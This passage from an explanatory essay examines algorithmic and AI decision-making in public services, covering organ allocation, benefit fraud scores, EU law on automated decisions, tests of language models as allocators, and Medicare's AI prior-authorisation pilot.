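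The network is now trying to write the good reasons for skipping patients into the rule. According to minutes from January 2026, OPTN was considering a faster route for hard-to-place kidneys, with fixed criteria for which ones qualify and time limits for decisions. Another idea was to let several hospitals consider an organ at once. It would still go to the highest-ranked patient whose hospital accepts. In the example above, the ten refusals would then take one hour instead of ten, and nobody would lose their place. Both proposals were still concepts. They would keep the override's speed while making it possible to see who used it and why.

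### Do human reviewers catch mistakes?

An override helps only if the person who holds it can recognise a bad result. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. Green worries that requiring human oversight makes a bad algorithm look safe and lets agencies and software companies shift the blame to frontline officials.

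Evidence from Allegheny County's hotline is more encouraging. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a period when a technical fault led the tool to show call workers wrong scores for some families. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Besides the score, they knew what the caller had alleged and could look up the family's records.

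Figures from Michigan's unemployment agency suggest how accurate a human reviewer would need to be. Its accusations were wrong in 85% of the cases that software decided alone and 44% of those that also involved staff. If the two groups of cases had started out alike, then for every 100 accusations, staff would have had to reject about 73 of the 85 false ones and keep all 15 true ones to reach 44%. Even after catching most of the mistakes, they would still have accused nearly as many innocent people as guilty ones.

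Members of the public seem to want human oversight. In the kidney interviews, 13 of the 20 people thought AI could be useful, and 17 wanted people to use it cautiously, with significant human oversight. These answers are evidence of what would make a system acceptable, but not of whether the oversight works.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are allowed if the person explicitly consents, if a contract requires them, or if a law permits them and protects the person's rights. Even with consent or a contract, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

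Having an official approve every output does not necessarily take an agency outside Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a benefits agency that nearly always acts on a fraud score could fall under Article 22 even though a person signs the letter. A score used only to choose whom to check is harder to classify, because being checked may not count as a significant effect. An unannounced home visit is more likely to count than a request for one payslip.

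The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would weaken a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March 2026 a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop the idea, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package that October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but this did not itself change Article 22.

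The EU's AI Act instead regulates systems by what people use them for. Its list of high-risk uses includes triaging patients in emergency health care. It also covers public authorities' use of AI to assess whether someone qualifies for essential benefits and services, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Providers of such systems must manage risks, check data quality, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires an authority that uses one to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Michigan's use of software that issued findings without any investigator would fail that requirement.

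These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them that summer, partly because the technical standards and guidance that providers need were late, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The new dates are:

| High-risk AI for benefits or emergency triage | When the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Put into use from 2 December 2027 | From the start |
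| In use earlier, with a significant design change after that date | From the change |
| In use earlier, unchanged, and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

France's family benefits agency began using its current fraud score in January 2026. If the score counts as high-risk and the agency doesn't significantly redesign it, it could stay in use for more than four years before the Act's high-risk rules apply. Until then, French courts can still apply data protection and discrimination law, as the groups suing the agency have asked.

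The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's averaging and New York's triage colours were rules of that kind, so European versions of them would probably fall outside the Act. Article 22 would protect better against a European Robodebt, because it applies to automated decisions of any kind that use personal data.

### Public registers

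A public algorithm register is a website where an authority lists the systems it uses and describes their purpose. Amsterdam's fraud score had an entry in the Dutch national register. Registers are a first step toward contestability, because people cannot challenge a system they have never heard of. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), a study of public participation in AI, treats registers as a partial model, with structured disclosure and channels for feedback.

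A register's usefulness depends on who writes the entries and who reads them. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a project on one city's register that brought together municipal staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups. The staff who publish the entries rely on information from the official who commissions and manages the system, so much of the description comes from the person with most reason to make it favourable. The organisers chose participants for their expertise. Even so, the project included several stages to familiarise them with the register and the system before they mapped its effects, and a benefit claimant trying to answer a letter gets no such preparation.

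A register also describes systems rather than individual decisions. An applicant in Amsterdam who found the entry could learn that software might flag an application for investigation, but not whether it had flagged theirs. They would need a notice with the decision to learn that, and someone with the power to change the decision.

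## What do these cases imply for AI systems that make public decisions?

People will probably object to AI decision-makers for the same reasons they objected to scoring rules: a badly chosen aim, mistakes repeated across thousands of cases, and no practical way to appeal. Those disputes are less useful for predicting how strongly people will object, because a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, differs from a points score in ways that could make its decisions easier or harder to accept.

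Somebody still has to choose what an AI system should aim for, and a better model can pursue a bad aim more efficiently. A model used in every office repeats its mistakes in every office, whereas a caseworker's mistaken belief affects only that caseworker's files. A better model also cannot create more of what is scarce. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) finds that prioritising people when there is very little to share inevitably creates worse-off groups, and that the size of the gap depends on how the priorities are structured. In North American homelessness services, single men have often been given low priority.

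The differences are clearest if the comparison is with a published points score, such as Pittsburgh's for ventilators.

| | Published points score | Language model judging each case |
|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider recheck a decision? | Yes, by adding up the points | Only with the same version of the model, and a second run may give a different answer |
| Who sets the weights? | A committee, in writing | The company that trained the model, unless the authority's instructions fix them |
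| What happens to facts with no place on the form? | The score ignores them | The model can take them into account |
| What reasons does a person get? | The sum itself | A written explanation, which may not describe what produced the decision |
| When does the rule change? | When the authority amends it | Also when the company replaces the model |

The third row describes an advantage. A model that read the whole file might have noticed that the claimant with no recorded foot problems was an amputee. It could also explain a decision in the claimant's own language. The other rows describe features that make a decision harder to contest.

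### The case against deciding by prediction

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that systems should count as illegitimate, until their developers show otherwise, if they use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. The four researchers, who later criticised the British liver score, call this large class of systems *predictive optimisation*. The definition excludes Robodebt, which predicted nothing, and software that learns to copy officials' past decisions.

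Researchers reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight with serious consequences, including tools for detaining defendants before trial, screening families for child abuse and assessing job applicants. They looked for seven flaws in each.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student likely to drop out may be moving to another city, so extra teaching won't help |
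| The target isn't what people care about | Courts want to know who will commit crimes, but the data record arrests |
| The training data don't match the people judged | Some courts use a tool trained where violent reoffending was over ten times as common, and so detain too many people |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A formula with two facts about a defendant nearly matched a commercial tool with 137 |
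| Errors fall unequally on different groups | If two groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated score can't give both the same rate of false alarms |
| Proper appeals use up the time that automation saves | None of the eight systems gave people a satisfactory way to contest a decision |
| People change their behaviour to suit the score | The American life-years formula for kidneys would have given patients less reason to look after their kidneys |

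Wang and colleagues found some evidence of every flaw in every system, and argue that redesigning the software can't remove the flaws. They also argue that developers win public acceptance by promising accuracy, fairness and efficiency, so an authority whose system breaks those promises is exceeding the power it was given. This argument doesn't rely on any particular theory of legitimacy.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that much of their evidence is partial or circumstantial. Their search also relied partly on newspaper articles about algorithms, which are more likely to cover systems that have caused trouble. The seven flaws they describe don't show that a system is worse than what it replaced, since a judge relying on intuition also predicts badly and is hard to challenge. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgment is inconsistent and biased, and that hand-written rules are often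 crude and untested.

The argument therefore supports moving the burden of proof more strongly than it supports a ban. Wang and colleagues list 27 questions that developers should have to answer before a system goes live. They would demand more of a public body than of a private firm, and more where people can't go elsewhere, the consequences are severe, or the system imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. A benefit fraud score meets all four conditions. Amsterdam accepted something like this burden when it tested its own score and abandoned it, but most of the authorities in this history left patients, claimants or journalists to prove the harm.

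Wang and colleagues also suggest partial lotteries, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard has an equal chance. They add that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would do serious harm. This may explain why the same researchers were less critical of using an algorithm to allocate livers. In their later essay, Narayanan and colleagues saw no obvious case against it, because survival is easier to predict than crime and a national service has to choose quickly among many patients.

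### Does automation favour adding up?

Narayanan and colleagues make a broader claim in the same essay, that automation has "privileged utilitarianism, as it is much more amenable to calculation". Utilitarianism is the view that the right choice is the one that produces the most good in total. A hospital's records contain survival dates, but they don't show how much a patient deserves a liver or whether a donor would have wanted it to go to someone nearby. A committee that needs a formula will therefore tend to choose one that maximizes a total, such as years of survival. Narayanan and colleagues don't reject such rules outright, but they want the public to choose them democratically and think that consulting people about a single formula isn't enough.

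The history of kidney allocation counts against the broad claim that automation favors maximizing total benefit because totals are easy to calculate. A queue is even easier to calculate than a total of life years, and the automated American system still ranks patients mostly by waiting time. Oregon's later formula for ranking treatments also gave points for patients' vulnerability. The claim is more convincing for machine learning, because a model needs an outcome to predict, and the outcomes agencies record are mostly deaths, costs and debts.

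A reader of the essay replied that the previous British rule for livers was also a statistical formula, and that calling a standard survival model "AI" is misleading. Both points are fair, since the 2018 change replaced one statistical rule with another that had a different aim. The objection to the five-year cap would be just as strong if a clerk had calculated the scores by hand.

Language models don't fit the claim neatly either. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested 11 of them on choices between the four standard principles of medical ethics: respecting patients' wishes, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. All of them put justice first, mostly in the sense of equal shares rather than extra help for those in greatest need. The kidney experiments below point the other way, so a government could not assume that a model making its decisions would or would not add up benefits.

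### Language models as allocators

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models the same choices between two kidney patients that earlier researchers had given to members of the public. When one patient was better placed on every count, the models nearly always agreed with people. But they often disagreed when the choice was contested, giving more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and less to time spent waiting.

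The models' priorities also differed. People generally put age ahead of drinking habits. Two of Google's Gemini models did the same, but a third, Gemini 2.0 Flash, always chose the lighter drinker, regardless of age. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of health or drinking. A hospital that switched from one Gemini model to another could therefore have reversed its priorities without any committee discussing it.

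Across 14 simple choices, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of the models' answers, depending on the model. Consistency is useful in an allocation rule, but a patient who gets a single firm answer can't see from it that about one person in six would have chosen differently. The models also rarely chose to toss a coin, though people often did.

Dickerson and colleagues adjusted four models using 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The best model then correctly predicted the same people's later choices 76.7% of the time, up from 58.0%. A simple decision tree trained on the same data was correct 77.6% of the time. For a choice that depends on three facts, a hospital could print the tree and use it without losing accuracy.

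In *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked three models whether a kidney suited a patient. A match was suitable if the blood types were compatible and the donor and patient were close enough in height and weight. Even when given these criteria, the models were right only 80% to 88% of the time. Ordinary software would also have done better here, since a few lines of code could apply the criteria without mistakes. When the models picked the best of 15 suitable patients without information on blood type, height or weight, two chose women disproportionately often and the third disproportionately chose men.

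Longer case files produced much less stable results. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) used real questionnaires from homeless households in St Louis. Two small language models repeatedly compared pairs of households and picked the one in greater need, and the researchers turned these choices into a ranking. They did this twice with each model, and the correlation between the two rankings was between 0.03 and 0.48.

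Each run used a different random 40% of the possible pairs, which explains some of the difference. But each run compared every one of the 325 single adults with about 130 others, so consistent judgments should have produced similar rankings. The facts that seemed to drive the choices also changed between runs. Living in a car slightly raised a family's assessed need for more intensive help in one account of the model's choices and lowered it in another, so an official could not have told a family which answer had counted against them.

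The rankings also had almost no relation to the city's vulnerability scores. This is weaker evidence against the models, because critics consider those scores biased and the scores barely predicted which families or young people caseworkers helped. In simpler comparisons between pairs of households, larger models chose much as members of the public did.

A follow-up by the same team, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, showed that consistency has two parts. Suppose a model puts household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. If there is one flat and the agency compares two households and then sets the winner against the third, the household that sits out the first round always gets the flat. The usual measure of such circular choices is

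ζ = 1 − (number of circular triples ÷ the largest possible number)

Thirty households form 4,060 possible groups of three, of which at most 1,120 can be circular. A model that chose at random would produce about 1,015 circular groups and score roughly 0.09, while one that produced none would score 1.

The second part is whether the model produces the same ranking when an agency runs it again. Pokharel and colleagues tested three small models on the homelessness data and on emergency hospital visits. Llama made the fewest circular choices in every test, but Qwen gave the steadiest rankings from one run to the next. An agency that checked only one kind of consistency could have picked the wrong model. Neither check would detect a model that was consistently biased.

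All the models in the kidney and homelessness experiments are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models should have little trouble with blood types and may contradict themselves less. But greater ability does not settle whether a patient's age should count more than their drinking, and people disagree about that too. These experiments are easier to run on models than on caseworkers, because researchers can give a model the same invented family's case a thousand times. This is a good reason to test models before using them and to keep the version that passed.

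### Medicare's AI reviewers

Since January 2026 the US government has used AI to review requests for treatment under Medicare, the federal health insurance for people who are disabled or 65 and over. Medicare had rarely required *prior authorisation*, or approval before treatment. A pilot called WISeR now requires it in six states for 13 services, including spinal injections for pain. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that the pilot is due to run until the end of 2031.

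Doctors send a patient's records to a private contractor, whose software can approve a request at once. Humata Health, the contractor in Oklahoma, says this happens in 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval. A human clinician must review every refusal, so on paper the software cannot refuse a request on its own, whereas Michigan's system made fraud findings automatically.

The payment system works against this safeguard. Contractors earn a share of what Medicare saves when it doesn't pay for a treatment. With a 10% share, for example, a contractor that refuses a US$3,000 procedure earns US$300 if the refusal stands, and nothing if it approves the request. Records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, show that poor quality scores cut a contractor's pay by only 5% to 10%, which would still leave at least US$270. The contractor earns nothing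 if the patient wins on appeal, but that deters wrong refusals only if enough patients appeal.

EFF's records show that two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. These figures don't prove the refusals were wrong. Officials chose these services because they suspected waste, and Medicare's spending on one of them, skin substitutes for wounds, had risen by nearly 700% in two years. The share of refusals overturned on appeal would be better evidence, though many patients never appeal.

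The delays are easier to establish. Contractors had three days to answer each request, but one answer took 83 days. Hospitals in Washington state said that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

It is less clear how much of this was due to AI. KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026) describes a radiologist who recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, and then received a refusal citing numbness. Doctors suspect that software invents such details, but Humata's chief executive had not heard of any such errors. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* traces some delays to faulty portals and billing. The Ohio contractor had warned the government before the launch that its software wasn't ready, and that it would approve everything automatically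 until it was.

Opponents have mostly attacked the contractors' incentives and the way the government introduced the WISeR pilot. EFF had to sue for the records. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the document launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies, and that officials should have sent it to Congress first. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026, which gives opponents another chance to stop it.

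Wang and colleagues describe an older example, COMPAS, a commercial score that courts across the United States use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Wrong criminal records have produced wrong scores, but defendants can't challenge the information the software uses about them. Like Medicare's contractors, the company that built COMPAS made choices that a public body would normally make. France's family benefits agency, by contrast, has published the code of its fraud score.

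### Would better results justify the authority?

In 2016, the philosopher John Danaher warned of "the threat of algocracy", or rule by algorithm. He started from an older argument that if some political decisions are better than others, and some people are better at making them, perhaps those people should rule. David Estlund had replied that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to command, because others can reasonably dispute who the experts are. Danaher worried that algorithms might make good decisions by methods nobody could follow, leaving citizens unable to understand public decisions or take part in them.

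Danaher doubted that keeping algorithms out of government, or making them easier for people to understand and work with, would succeed without giving up other things people value. The British liver score suggests that he was too pessimistic about making them understandable, at least for fixed formulas. Sarah Meredith needed only an online calculator to see how the score treated people like her.

Reuben Binns and Seth Lazar ask what reasons an authority owes the people it governs. Binns argues that the authority must justify an algorithm's decisions by principles that all reasonable people could accept, even if they would have chosen differently. A hospital could try to use such principles to defend counting a patient's age or drinking, but it could not defend counting a factor that it didn't know its language model was using.

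Lazar argues that those in power owe the explanation to the whole political community as well as to the person affected, because citizens need to judge whether that power is being used properly. Letters to individuals can't show them this. A letter telling a mother in Rotterdam why the city was investigating her would not have shown that the city's fraud score ranked women as riskier than men. Outsiders found that out by testing the whole model.

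The opposing view is that an authority can earn its right to decide by deciding well. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate for people who would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying it than by relying on their own judgment. In 2023, Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues made a similar argument about allocating livers for transplant. They argued that nobody should use AI if it is less accurate or consistent than human decision-makers, but that refusing to use it may be wrong if it is more so. When they tested ChatGPT, its answers were inconsistent and sometimes contradictory.

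Insisting on a familiar procedure can lead to more deaths. New York developed its ventilator guidelines through public consultation, but in simulation, following them led to additional deaths. If an AI system reliably saved 20 more patients a year than a committee did, anyone who preferred the committee would owe those patients an explanation.

Whether an automated system gives better results depends on the measure, and the fiercest disputes over allocation have been about which measure to use. British officials could point to fewer deaths on the waiting list, while younger patients could point to the decades of life that the score did not count. Better results can justify using software to forecast who will survive once a legitimate body has decided that survival is what counts, but they can't justify letting software choose between survival, need and waiting time, because that choice determines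 which results count as better.

### Rules that software finds and people can read

AI systems can sometimes provide the benefit of machine learning without replacing a published rule. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) tried this in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, which looks at donated kidneys in the United States, where nearly 30% of recovered kidneys are never transplanted. They wanted a rule for when saving a hard-to-place kidney justifies skipping patients in the official order.

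Let *p* be the chance that a patient will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. If wasting a kidney has a cost of 1 and a needless skip has a cost of β, then

cost of keeping to the order = 1 − p

cost of going out of order = β × p

Offering a kidney out of order is better when *p* is below 1 ÷ (1 + β). Pollack and colleagues treat a needless skip as half as bad as a wasted kidney, so they set β at 0.5, which gives a threshold of two-thirds.

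Their software learned explicit rules from past offers, such as combinations of the donor's age and kidney function, and estimated a range for *p* under each rule. It recommends an action only if the whole range falls on one side of the threshold. If the range is 40% to 55%, for example, it recommends offering the kidney out of order. If the range is 60% to 75%, it makes no recommendation. Two sets of rules settled 93.5% of the 21,574 test kidneys, and the remaining 6.5% would go to a person. The study used a more complex model instead of a person, so it doesn't show how well people would handle the hard cases.

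Readable rules lose little accuracy. A single decision tree correctly predicted early acceptance for 78.8% of kidneys, compared with 81.5% for the most accurate model, which people can't interpret, and about 74% for the standard kidney quality score. The rules flagged 70.1% of the better-quality kidneys that hospitals had discarded, although a flagged kidney might still not be transplanted.

Past offers show what hospitals did, which may not be what they should have done. Pollack and colleagues therefore had an AI agent compare the rules with medical research and mark those that doctors might want to reverse. This was possible because there were only 113 rules, each of which a doctor could read. A patient who lost a place in line could also find out which rule was responsible.

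The transplant network's board would still have to choose β. If it thought a needless skip was twice as bad as a wasted kidney, the threshold would fall to one-third, and the kidney with a 40% to 55% chance would stay in the official order. More data would narrow that range, but it wouldn't determine β, and the board would have to defend its choice to the patients the network skipped.
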